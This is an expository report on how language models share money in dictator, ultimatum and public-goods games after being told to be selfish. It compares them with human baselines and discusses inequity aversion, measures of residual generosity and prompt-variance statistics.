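# Language-model generosity under selfish instructions in dictator, ultimatum and public-goods games

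## The three games, what self-interest predicts and what people do

Experimental economists use three short games, the dictator game, the ultimatum game and the public-goods game, to measure how much money people will give up for others. Each game has a definite best choice for a player who cares only about money, but many people choose something else. In recent years, researchers have also run these games with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and some first told the model to be selfish.

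Suppose a researcher tells a model that it cares only about its own earnings. The researcher then says that it has $100 and may give any part of the money to an anonymous stranger, who has no say in the matter. Taken literally, the first instruction means the model should give nothing. If it gives $20, it may have misunderstood the game, or its training may favor sharing so strongly that it shares despite the instruction.

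A selfish instruction is any prompt text that tells a model to pursue only its own payoff, whether as a goal, a preference, a trait or a character. Many experiments include no such instruction, and this report calls what a model gives in them default giving. Even an equal split in these experiments is not evidence that the model resists selfish instructions, because it received none.

Readers also need two comparisons to interpret the 20 dollars. The first is the self-interest prediction, the choice that game theory derives for a player who values only its own money and expects the others to do the same. The second is the human baseline, the average behavior of people in the same game. These people usually received no instruction about their motives either, so the human baseline is more comparable to a model's default giving than to its behavior under a selfish instruction.

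### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to a recipient, who starts with nothing and cannot reward or punish the choice. A dictator who values only money therefore keeps it all, whatever they believe about the recipient. For this reason, *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) treats any gift as non-strategic, a sign of generosity, fairness or concern for the other person.

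The usual source for human giving is Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study of dictator experiments. Einwiller and colleagues report that people in those experiments gave away about 28 percent on average. Zhang and Ortmann redid Engel's analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and found it robust, except that dictators gave less when they could also take money from the recipient. Engel had not found that effect to be statistically significant.

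Dictators' gifts vary widely around the average. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, a review of the human evidence, point out that gifts cluster at nothing and at half. So a model that gives 28 dollars out of 100 every time would match the human mean but behave like few people. The review also describes an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, who varied the price of giving, so that a dollar from the dictator could be worth more or less than a dollar to the recipient. About 23 percent of their dictators were perfectly selfish and 14 percent always equalized the two payoffs. Most of the rest fell between selfishness and some kind of concern for the recipient.

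Misunderstanding the game does not explain most of people's giving. Capraro and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators who had all correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most money. They still gave 30.8 percent on average.

Human giving does depend on the other options available, though. In an experiment by John List, dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and the dictator could give the recipient up to $5. About 70 percent gave something, most often $2.50. List then added the option of taking $1 from the recipient. Only a fifth of the dictators took the dollar, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice became giving nothing. The baseline of 28 percent therefore applies under the standard rules, and a study that changes those rules needs a different baseline.

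### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. The two divide the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer.

Economists solve this game by backward induction, which starts from the last move. Suppose the proposer again has $100 to divide in whole dollars. The responder moves last, and a responder who wants only money accepts any offer of $1 or more and is indifferent between accepting and refusing $0. A proposer who expects this keeps as much as possible. Fehr and Schmidt note in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) that there are two solutions when money has a smallest unit. In one, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts. In the other, the proposer offers one unit because the responder would refuse an offer of nothing. Offers of $0 and $1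 therefore fit the self-interest prediction equally well.

People offer far more in the ultimatum game than self-interest predicts. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4 percent of the sum. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) summarizes several meta-analyses and reports that half is the most common offer. Ultimatum offers are also more tightly clustered than dictator gifts. In the experiments Fehr and Schmidt tabulate, 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent.

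Larger stakes lower offers only slightly. The predicted offer falls by less than six percentage points between the smallest sum in Oosterbeek and colleagues' data and the largest, which was worth 17.6 percent of a country's annual output per person. But their analysis excludes experiments with hypothetical money, which is what language models typically play for.

Responders in the same data rejected 16.2 percent of offers on average. This figure understates people's willingness to reject low offers, because proposers seldom make them. Rejection rates by size of offer are more informative. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of an economics textbook, gives these rates for a group of Kenyan farmers and a group of American students. The table adds the proposer's expected earnings from each offer, calculated as the share kept multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

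| Offer (% of the sum) | Farmers rejecting | Proposer's expected payoff among farmers | Students rejecting | Proposer's expected payoff among students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 40% | 54 |
| 20 | 90% | 8 | 35% | 52 |
| 30 | 48% | 36 | 15% | 60 |
| 40 | 4% | 58 | 10% | 54 |
| 50 | 0% | 50 | 0% | 50 |

A purely selfish proposer would maximize their expected payoff by offering 40 percent to these farmers and 30 percent to the students. Those were also the most common offers that the two groups made. An offer well above the minimum may therefore be self-interested if the proposer expects low offers to be rejected. A model told to be greedy that offers 30 dollars out of 100 is not necessarily being generous, since it may predict that the responder would reject a lower offer.

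Under a selfish instruction, the quantity of interest is therefore residual generosity, the amount a model gives beyond what a purely self-interested player with the same beliefs about the others would give. That player gives nothing in the dictator game, so everything the model gives there is residual generosity. The subtraction is harder for an ultimatum proposer, because the self-interested offer depends on which offers the proposer believes the responder will accept.

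Human proposers do seem to go beyond strategy, at least some of the time. Capraro and colleagues cite several studies in which offers were typically larger than the amount that the proposers themselves thought the responder would accept. The responder's decision is cleaner evidence, since turning down a positive offer in a single game costs money whatever one believes about the proposer. (It is odd to call a rejection generous. It is a departure from self-interest all the same, and a selfish instruction ought to remove it.)

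How often people reject a given offer varies across studies and populations. The students in the table rejected 40 percent of the 10 percent offers, whereas Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, cite a rejection rate of 90 percent for offers of that size. According to CORE Econ, rural Missourians rejected low offers more often than the Kenyan farmers did, and responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of more than half. Mean offers also vary, from 26 percent in a small Peruvian sample to 51 percent in a small Japanese one. A claim that a model "plays like a human" in this game should therefore specify the human population used for comparison.

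### The public-goods game

In the public-goods game N players each hold an endowment e and decide, at the same time, how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a number m and divides the result equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. If player i contributes cᵢ, that player ends the round with

payoffᵢ = e − cᵢ + (m/N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

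The marginal per-capita return, m/N, is the amount a contributor gets back from each unit contributed. The game is a dilemma only if m/N is below one, so that contributing loses the contributor money, and m is above one, so that contributing raises the group's total.

Take four players with 20 dollars each and m = 1.6, so that each dollar in the pool returns 40 cents to every player. If all four contribute everything, the pool of 80 dollars grows to 128 and each player leaves with 32. If nobody contributes, each leaves with the original 20. Now let three contribute everything while the fourth keeps the 20 dollars. The pool of 60 grows to 96, everyone receives 24, and the fourth player walks away with 44. From one player's point of view the choice looks like this:

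| This player's choice | The other three contribute 20 each | The other three contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes 20 | 32 | 8 |
| Keeps 20 | 44 | 20 |

A player who keeps the money earns 12 dollars more in both columns. The same holds for any other contributions the three might make, because each dollar a player contributes returns only 40 cents to that player. A self-interested player in a single round therefore contributes nothing, whatever they expect the others to do.

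Public-goods experiments often run for a fixed number of rounds, and backward induction predicts zero contributions in all of them. In the last round, nobody has a reason to contribute. Nothing done in the round before can change that, so nobody contributes then either, and so on back to the first round. This argument assumes that every player is selfish and expects the others to be selfish too. A selfish player who thinks the others will match high contributions might contribute early and stop near the end, so early contributions in a repeated game may be strategic, just as ultimatum offers may be.

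John Ledyard's 1995 survey found that people in one-shot public-goods games and in the opening rounds of repeated ones contribute about half of their endowment, roughly midway between nothing and the amount that would be best for the group, and that contributions decline with repetition. Contributions also depend heavily on the rules. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments with nearly full cooperation, in which players could talk beforehand or pay to punish one another, and others in which the vast majority ended up contributing nothing. A model that plays a single round should be compared with the opening figure of about half, because comparing it with human behavior in a tenth round would make it look far more generous than it is.

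### Inequity aversion

Why do people depart from the prediction in all three games? One influential answer is that they dislike unequal outcomes, in either direction. Fehr and Schmidt wrote this down as a utility function, a formula for how much a player values a given set of payoffs. With N players receiving payoffs x₁ to x_N, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(N − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(N − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

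where both sums run over all the other players j. The term xᵢ is the player's own money. The parameter αᵢ measures how much the player minds being behind: the first sum adds up the gaps to everyone who has more. The parameter βᵢ measures how much the player minds being ahead, and the second sum adds up the gaps to everyone who has less. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the weight of inequality from growing with the size of the group.

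Fehr and Schmidt assume that βᵢ is at least zero, below one, and no larger than αᵢ. This means that nobody enjoys being ahead, nobody would throw away a dollar just to shrink their own lead by a dollar, and being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. They set no upper limit on αᵢ. A player with αᵢ = 4 would give up one dollar to reduce a richer player's payoff by 1.25 dollars. A purely selfish player has αᵢ = βᵢ = 0, and telling a model to be selfish in effect asks it to adopt these values.

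The formula predicts that a dictator will give if β is above 0.5, because passing on one dollar costs the dictator one dollar and narrows the gap by two. Such a dictator keeps giving until the split is even. In the ultimatum game, the formula predicts that a responder will reject any share below α/(1 + 2α). This cutoff is 20 percent of the sum when α = 1/3 and 30 percent when α = 0.75, and it never reaches half.

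In the four-player public-goods example, if the other three contribute everything, holding back one dollar gains a player 60 cents and puts that player one dollar ahead of each of the others, so someone with β above 0.6 prefers to contribute. If the others contribute nothing, the same person also contributes nothing, because contributing would lose money and leave them behind the others. Such an inequity-averse player is a conditional cooperator, and a few selfish players can lead a group of them to contribute less. This is one possible explanation for the decline in contributions over rounds.

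The formula is a useful but incomplete description of people. It implies that dictators give either nothing or exactly half, except at β = 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the behavior of a fair number of dictators suggests a dislike of being ahead that is more complicated than the formula assumes. According to Capraro and colleagues, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin found that inequity aversion was consistent with 75 percent of the data from their own dictator experiments, narrow self-interest with 68 percent, and a preference for raising everybody's payoffs with 97 percent.

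People's choices depend on wording as well as payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public-goods game, people cooperate at different rates depending on whether the experimenter calls it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". Payoffs alone cannot explain the difference, because they are the same under both names. So some sensitivity to phrasing would not, by itself, distinguish a language model from people.

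### Instruction-tuned models, system prompts and personas

In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. At this stage it will continue a passage without necessarily doing what the passage asks. Developers then train it further, in what is called post-training, usually to produce an instruction-tuned model that follows requests and gives answers people rate well. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and the training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. Araujo and Uhlig describe this technique as a key step in steering a model toward being a helpful assistant. It is not obvious how such training should affect a model's behavior under a selfish instruction, because it rewards obedience and may also reward sounding fair.

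The text that a model receives usually has two parts. The system prompt comes first and gives directions for the whole conversation. A company that builds a product on the model normally writes it, and the person chatting may never see it. The user prompt is the request itself. A system prompt can be a single line, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or a long document like those AI companies write for their own chatbots. Einwiller and colleagues used both kinds in their dictator games. Their user prompt described the game, in which the model has a certain sum and must decide how to divide it "between you and a participant." A researcher can put a selfish instruction in either prompt.

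A persona is a description of a character or trait that the prompt asks the model to adopt. Sreedhar and Chilton, for instance, gave one model playing the ultimatum game a biography that included the line "Proposer is greedy" and was hidden from the other model. A persona like this is a selfish instruction. If a persona lists only an age and an occupation, it doesn't specify the character's motives, and whatever the model gives in that role is still default giving.

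## How models are told to be selfish and how the remaining generosity is measured

The wording of a selfish instruction affects whether a gift counts as disobedience. Some prompts state what the model cares about or should achieve. Others describe a kind of person, and the model has to infer how that person would behave.

### Five kinds of selfish instruction

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) used the strictest wording in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They told models "You only care about your own payoff", which rules out even a slight concern for the recipient, and had them play dictator games with two options. In one game, "Left" gives the dictator 600 and the recipient 400, while "Right" gives the dictator 300 and the recipient 700. A player who follows the instruction has to choose Left.

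Some prompts tell the model to maximize its own payoff. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff" in a repeated public-goods game and "Maximize your individual point accumulation" in a second version. The second wording is slightly stricter, since a model following the first could still give some weight to the other player's points.

In a one-shot dictator game, the only correct choice under a selfish goal is to give nothing. In Long and Teplica's game, two players each receive 10 points per round for 20 rounds, and each point contributed returns 0.8 points to the contributor. Each player earns 16 points a round if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes. As in other repeated public-goods games, contributing can be selfish if a model expects its partner to match it, so the goal determines the correct contribution only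 when the model's beliefs about its partner are known.

Telling a model that it is selfish is a looser instruction than telling it "You only care about your own payoff", because selfishness comes in degrees. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, told a model "You are a selfish decision maker" and compared its gifts with those it made when "generous" replaced "selfish". The prompts differ by only that word, so their length and their description of the game can't explain a difference in giving. But most people would call a dictator who gives away $10 out of $100 selfish, so a model that gives $10 under the selfish prompt has arguably followed the instruction, though the same gift would contradict "You only care about your own payoff".

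Some prompts give the model a character to play, which adds detail but also leaves more room for interpretation. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, roles such as "a cunning strategist who prioritizes your own well-being and success" and "a ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain". They wrote three characters for each motive so that the results would not depend on a single description.

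Characters often combine a motive with an occupation, so if the ruthless trader gives little, the word "trader" may be part of the reason. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) assigned models occupations without any selfish instruction and had them play several economic games. The occupations significantly changed the models' choices in 48 percent of comparisons, compared with 26 percent for gender, age, education and ethnicity. An experimenter could check whether the occupation matters by adding an equities trader with no stated motive.

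Phelps and Russell classified the trader as competitive and used the strategist, a "shrewd businessperson" and a "calculating politician" for selfishness. Selfish and competitive players both keep everything in a dictator game, but they may respond differently to a low offer in an ultimatum game. If the proposer offers $10 out of $100, a selfish responder accepts because $10 is better than nothing. A competitive responder may refuse, because accepting leaves them $80 behind and refusing leaves the two players level. A model playing a ruthless character may therefore be following its role correctly when it rejects a low offer, so the rejection is weak evidence of whether the model cares about fairness.

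Finally, a prompt can set a standard of reasoning, for example by calling the model "a rationally optimizing agent". Economists usually call a person rational if their choices are consistent, whatever the person wants, so a dictator who strongly dislikes having more than the other player optimizes by giving half. The phrase can still sound selfish to people who have taken introductory economics.

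Wang and colleagues had models divide points between themselves and another player at varying exchange rates. They scored the choices for consistency, with 1 meaning that the choices were consistent with maximizing some utility function. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.994. In an ordinary dictator game, it gave away $50 out of $100 in all 100 runs. By default, the model is almost perfectly rational in the economists' sense and shares equally. "Rationally optimizing" is therefore a selfish instruction only if the prompt also tells the model to optimize its own payoff.

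Some prompts mix several of these kinds of instruction. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment in which Guo prompted GPT-3.5 to pretend to be a human whose priorities included "profit maximization, strategic thinking". A second version added "social preferences" to the list. The first version combines a goal with a standard of reasoning, but it also includes an instruction to imitate a human, and humans often share.

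A selfish instruction can also appear in the description of the game, where it is easy to miss. In Phelps and Russell's dictator game, every group's prompt included the sentence "The object is to earn money for yourself", even that of the control group, which had plain roles such as "You are a helpful assistant". The experiment treats the control group's giving as a baseline, but it is instructed giving under the definitions used here. The altruistic characters received the same sentence and a direction to act consistently with their role, so their instructions conflicted.

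### Three measures

In a hypothetical dictator game with $100, a model gives $40 by default and $10 after a selfish instruction, while people give $28 on average. There are three reasonable ways to measure the model's remaining generosity.

- **Residual generosity** is the whole $10, or 10 percentage points, because a self-interested dictator gives nothing.
- **The share of default giving removed** is the drop divided by default giving: (40 − 10)/40 = 75 percent.
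- **The fraction of the human baseline** is instructed giving divided by average human giving: 10/28, or about 36 percent.

The first figure is the most useful to someone who wants the model to handle money for them, because it is the amount the remaining generosity would cost them. The second measures how strongly the model responded to the instruction. The third gives a sense of scale but is the easiest to misread.

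The measures can rank models differently. In the table, model A is the one just described, and B and C are also hypothetical.

| Model | Default giving | Instructed giving | Residual generosity | Share removed | Fraction of human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | $10 | 10 points | 75% | 36% |
| B | $12 | $10 | 10 points | 17% | 36% |
| C | $50 | $25 | 25 points | 50% | 89% |

Models A and B give the same amount under the selfish instruction, but the instruction barely changed B's giving. It cut C's giving by a much larger share, yet C still gives more than twice as much as B. C therefore looks more obedient than B judged by the share of giving removed alone, but less obedient judged by residual generosity alone.

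The share removed is also unreliable when default giving is close to zero, because small changes then produce large percentages. Horton and colleagues found, for example, that Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, already chose rather selfishly when the prompt gave it no preferences.

In the ultimatum game, the share removed needs an adjustment because part of a proposer's offer may be self-interested. Suppose a model offers $45 by default and $35 after a selfish instruction, and believes that offering $30 would earn it the most on average. Its residual generosity is $5. The instruction removed 22 percent of the whole offer, but 67 percent of the generous part, which is $10 of the $15 above $30. To calculate this, a researcher has to find out which offers the model expects the responder to accept.

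In games with two options, the measure of generosity is how often a model picks the generous one. What that choice costs the dictator depends on the game. In the Left-or-Right example above, it costs 300. In another two-option game, which Phelps and Russell describe, the dictator gives up 100 so that the recipient gains 400. Picking the generous option in 10 percent of runs of either game is therefore not comparable with giving away 10 percent of an endowment.

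### Instructed models and uninstructed people

The third measure divides the behavior of a model that received a selfish instruction by the behavior of people who received none. Any gap between the two therefore combines the effect of the instruction with any other differences between models and people. In the hypothetical game, model A gives $12 more than people when neither has received an instruction. Only after the selfish instruction does it give less than uninstructed people, by $18.

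Horton and colleagues choose good baselines for the two-option games. They compare the default behavior of models that received no persona with human choices, and the behavior of models given a persona with the choices a perfectly obedient player would make. A model told to care only about its own payoff is therefore judged against self-interest.

A fair human comparison would be an experiment that told people to care only about their own earnings. Some of them might still give. The dictators in Capraro and colleagues' review who understood the game still gave money away, but nobody had told them to maximize their earnings.

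The nearest evidence comes from research on experimenter demand, the worry that participants do what they think the researchers want. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) created such demand in 11 classic tasks to see how much it could change people's behavior. About 19,000 people took part online, and the tasks included dictator and ultimatum games, according to the World Bank blog post *more experimenter demand effects*. In the weaker treatment, the researchers told one group they expected a result in one direction and told another group they expected the opposite.

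The estimated bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which is small. Wang and colleagues report that human choices in five game decisions had an average standard deviation of about 23 percent of the available range. On that scale, the average bound is roughly 3 percentage points. By comparison, the selfish trait lowered giving by 24 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

The people and the models received different kinds of prompts, so the eightfold difference doesn't measure how much more suggestible models are. A participant who hears that the researchers expect small gifts can still decide how much to give, whereas "You are a selfish decision maker" assigns the model a selfish role. An outright instruction would probably move people by more than 3 points, though we can't tell from these experiments how much more.

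### Real and hypothetical money

People in economic experiments usually play for real money. Researchers can't observe what participants privately want, but they can make a choice valuable to them by paying for it, an idea known as induced value theory. If participants take home the money they keep, giving some away costs them real money.

Experiments usually describe a payment to the model without making one. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) tells the model in a dictator prompt that the tokens it does not give away are "yours to keep" and that the recipient's tokens will be "converted into dollars". A model has no use for the tokens it keeps. Long and Teplica's models played for points with no stated value. Of the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four described a hypothetical payment, six described none, and two described one for only some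 tasks.

Wang and colleagues call the human research on real versus hypothetical pay inconclusive, so it is unclear whether people are more generous when the money is hypothetical and giving it away costs them nothing. Messé (1971) found that people recruited to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money cooperated more than people recruited for research credit, the opposite of what we would expect if real money reduced generosity. The size of the reward made no significant difference. For models, Wang and colleagues found that hypothetical payments had no substantial effect on the consistency of choices. They suspect that removing these payments would change little in general, but they measured consistency rather than generosity, and GPT-4o's equal splits show that the two can differ.

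Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich tried to give OpenAI models a real stake by paying them in usage tokens, the units by which the company charges for its models. They first offered each model a range of payoffs with no other player involved, to check whether it would take the largest. The models then played dictator games in which the recipient was another AI agent, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. Only the most advanced model usually took the largest payoff in the first task. It was also the most generous dictator, sharing with other AI agents at rates similar to those among people, but it gave substantially less to the experimenter or the charity.

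The first task is a control for whether the model understands that more tokens are better. The model took the larger payoff when nobody else was involved, which makes it harder to attribute the sharing to misunderstanding. But these experiments didn't tell the model to be selfish, so they measure default giving.

It is also doubtful that usage tokens reward a model the way money rewards a person, who can spend it. Unless the reward reaches the model in some way other than the prompt, a real payment and an imaginary one give it the same input, because the prompt can be identical whether or not the experimenter keeps the promise.

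The lack of real payment is a less serious problem when a model is instructed to be selfish. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers can't really pay a model, so the feasible alternative is to instruct it to maximize its hypothetical payoff. This instruction partly replaces the money used in human experiments. If a model is told to "Maximize your individual point accumulation" and gives points away, it has failed to follow the instruction, even if the points are worth nothing.

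This argument is weaker for traits and characters. A selfish person might give away play money, so a model playing one could do the same without leaving the role.

### Averages and repeated runs

Models can behave differently and still have the same average gift. Model A's average of $10 could come from giving $10 every time, which would mean it always shares a little despite the instruction. It could also come from giving nothing in four runs out of five and $50 in the fifth, which would mean it usually obeys the instruction completely but sometimes ignores it. All three measures would be identical in both cases.

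The distinction also affects comparisons with people, who tend to give either nothing or half. If 44 percent of dictators gave nothing and 56 percent gave half, the mean gift would be 28 percent. Studies should therefore report how often a model gives nothing and how often it splits the money equally.

The mean also depends on how the researcher gets answers from the model. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. At a temperature of 0, it picks the most probable one. The version of model A that gives nothing in four runs out of five would then give nothing every time, and its residual generosity would fall from 10 points to zero even though the model is the same. Of the 12 experiments in Wang and colleagues' review, three used a temperature of 0 and five used a temperature of 1.

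Zhang and colleagues compute the average gift from the model's probabilities instead of sampling answers. They take the ten most probable next pieces of text, discard any that aren't valid gifts, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If a model assigns 60 percent to "0", 30 percent to "50" and the rest to invalid answers, the average gift is (0.3 × 50)/0.9, or about $17. This method gives a precise figure for one prompt but doesn't measure how the figure would change if the prompt were worded differently.

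Running one prompt many times has the same limitation. A hundred people in a dictator game are a hundred different people, and their choices carry information about a population. A hundred runs of GPT-4o that all end in a gift of $50 carry little more information than the first few. Other models vary more. Wang and colleagues calculated the average spread of choices across five game decisions, as a fraction of the available range:

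| Player | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.218 |
| People | 0.231 |

Llama's spread is close to the human one, but it comes from random choices by a single model, while the human spread comes mostly from differences between people.

The statistical consequence is easy to work out. Suppose a researcher tests P wordings of a prompt, runs each R times, and wants to estimate the average gift over all reasonable wordings. If σ²(wording) is the variance between wordings and σ²(run) the variance between runs of the same wording, then

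variance of the estimate = σ²(wording)/P + σ²(run)/(P × R)

More runs of the same wordings shrink only the second term, which comes from variation between runs. If the standard deviations between wordings and between runs are both 10 points, one wording with 100 runs gives a standard error of about 10 points. A researcher who considered only the variation between those runs would calculate 1 point and be far too confident. With 20 wordings and five runs each, also 100 runs in total, the true standard error is about 2.4 points.

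Several studies vary their prompts for this reason. Einwiller and colleagues wrote many neutral versions of their prompts by hand. Phelps and Russell randomly varied six features, including capitalization, the partner's pronoun and the order of the options, which gives 216 possible combinations for each character. They drew 30 combinations for each of their 15 characters and treated each of the 450 resulting prompts as a participant. They treated the incidental features as a source of random variation, much like age or gender in a human sample. But the 90 "participants" in the selfish group come from only three characters, all played by GPT-3.5.

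Long and Teplica also reworded their instructions for a second study, but at the same time they stopped repeating the rules each round and asking the models to explain their choices. The new wording is therefore only one possible reason for any difference in contributions between the two studies.

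## Dictator game: how much models give after a selfish instruction

### One word changed

Zhang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of a selfish instruction in this game, because their prompts differed by a single word. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, $100 to divide with another player and asked it to reply with only the amount it would give, as a whole number. The neutral system prompt began "You are a decision maker", and the other two added "generous" or "selfish" before "decision maker".

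| Decision maker in the prompt | Average gift |
|---|---|
| No adjective | 46.4% |
| "generous" | 49.1% |
| "selfish" | 22.1% |

The word "generous" raised the model's giving by less than 3 percentage points, since it was already giving away almost half. Giving fell by 24 points, or 52 percent of the default, when the prompt said "selfish" instead. The model still gave 22.1 percent after reading that it was selfish, and all of this counts as residual generosity. It is 79 percent of the 28 percent that people gave with no instruction.

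Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight more pairs of prompts. They changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, swapped "selfish" for "egoistic" and "generous" for "prosocial", and reworded the task, for instance by asking the model to "allocate" the money. In every pair, the model gave less under the selfish prompt.

These eight pairs add only six new selfish prompts, because two pairs reuse a selfish prompt from another pair and change only the generous side. All six describe a trait, and none specifies what the model should maximize. The pairs also compare selfish prompts with generous ones and leave out the neutral prompt. They show that the gap between the two sides is stable, but not that models still give about half their default amount under every selfish wording.

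### Default giving for comparison

An average default gift of 46 percent is typical for a language model. Einwiller and colleagues had eight models divide money without any selfish instruction, using ten neutral versions of the request and running each ten times. Most models tended to split the money equally, whatever the system prompt, amount or currency. When they didn't, they usually gave more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, and only Qwen leaned toward keeping it.

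How much models give by default depends on the prompt. The long system prompt that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot made four of the eight models noticeably more generous. Gemini gave far more when the currency was written as "BTC" than when it was written as "Bitcoin". A drop in giving after a selfish instruction therefore shows the instruction's effect only if the rest of the prompt stays the same, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' test.

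Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that offers varied much more among ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their version, the recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps everything, so offering nothing is still the selfish choice. The table gives approximate default offers, calculated from their regressions, for prompts that address the model as the dictator and don't ask for an explanation.

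| Model | Default offer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49% |
| OLMo 2 | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 54% |

Some of these offers changed a great deal when the prompt asked the model to advise the dictator instead of playing. The size of the sum hardly mattered. Gemma 3 offers nothing even without a selfish instruction, so an offer of nothing after one would not show that it had obeyed.

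Cook and colleagues also assigned models personas and concluded that personas have a limited effect. They drew 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset, such as Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary in Dallas. The choice of persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but at most 6 percent in any other model's. The descriptions cover age, work, education and temperament but don't tell the model to pursue its own payoff, so the finding is about default giving. A model that personas barely affect might still respond strongly to the word "selfish".

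The same caution applies to Ji Ma's *Can machines think like humans?* (2024), which Einwiller and colleagues call the closest study to their own. Ma varied demographic details, personality traits and temperature, but a personality trait counts as a selfish instruction only if it directs the character toward its own gain.

### Inequity aversion and an average gift of 22 percent

Equal splits are what Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts for a dictator whose β, the dislike of being ahead, is above one half. Call the whole sum 1 and the gift p. Up to an equal split, the dictator keeps 1 − p and is ahead by 1 − 2p, so the dictator's utility is

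U(p) = (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)p

This is a straight line in p, so the best gift is nothing if β is below one half and half the money if β is above it. A gift in between can be best only if β is exactly one half. Giving more than half is never best, because each further dollar costs the dictator money and widens a gap in the recipient's favor.

Cook and colleagues fitted a version of this formula that allows for random variation in the answers. They swap Fehr and Schmidt's α and β, but this report keeps the original order, with α for the dislike of being behind and β for the dislike of being ahead. Eight models have an α between about 1.1 and 2.3 and a β between about 1.5 and 3.7. Llama 4 Maverick has a β of only 0.17, which indicates very little dislike of being ahead. Gemma 3 has no estimates because its offers never varied.

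Cook and colleagues compare the models with human values from a 2022 meta-study by Nunnari and Pozzi. Converted from logarithms, these are 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β. They don't say whether they reversed the letters for the human values too, but their conclusion holds either way, because the eight models exceed both human values on both parameters.

The exact sizes of the estimates are less reliable. The fitted formula has three unknowns (the dislike of being behind, the dislike of being ahead and the amount of randomness), but a dictator's choices determine only two rates: how quickly offers become rarer below half and how quickly they become rarer above it. Many combinations of the three unknowns therefore fit equally well, including some with no dislike of being behind. But if that dislike is not negative, the dislike of being ahead must be at least 0.7 for each of the eight models, which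 is above both human values and high enough to predict an equal split.

Under the formula, a player with fixed preferences would give either nothing or half. To average 22 percent after the selfish instruction, Llama would have to give nothing in 56 percent of runs, where the instruction worked completely, and half the money in the other 44 percent, where it failed completely.

The formula could also be wrong about language models. Llama might give about $22 every time as a compromise, or it might be entirely selfish but make random errors. A selfish Llama choosing among gifts of $0, $10, $20 and so on up to $100 would also give $22 on average if each extra $10 made a gift 29 percent less likely.

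| Explanation of the $22 average | Gives nothing | Gives exactly half | Gives more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same compromise every time | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Either nothing or half | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Selfish with random errors | 30% | 5% | 11% |

These frequencies would distinguish between the explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report only smoothed curves, which spread a spike at $50 over the neighboring amounts. The average still implies that if the model never gives more than half, it gives something at least 44 percent of the time.

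### Models told that they only care about their own payoff

In Horton and colleagues' two-option games, models told "You only care about your own payoff" chose the option that paid them more almost every time. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model each played six games 100 times at a temperature of 1. The two failures that Horton and colleagues name happened under a different instruction. When told to care only about fairness, DeepSeek and Llama did not choose the more equal option in one of the games.

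The result comes from six games, each with different payoffs. *General Social Agents* (2025) takes them from Charness and Rabin's 2002 experiments with people. By default, GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek tended to choose the option with the larger combined payoff, so the instruction replaced that rule with a selfish one. Llama-3-70B already leaned toward the selfish option, so it had less to change.

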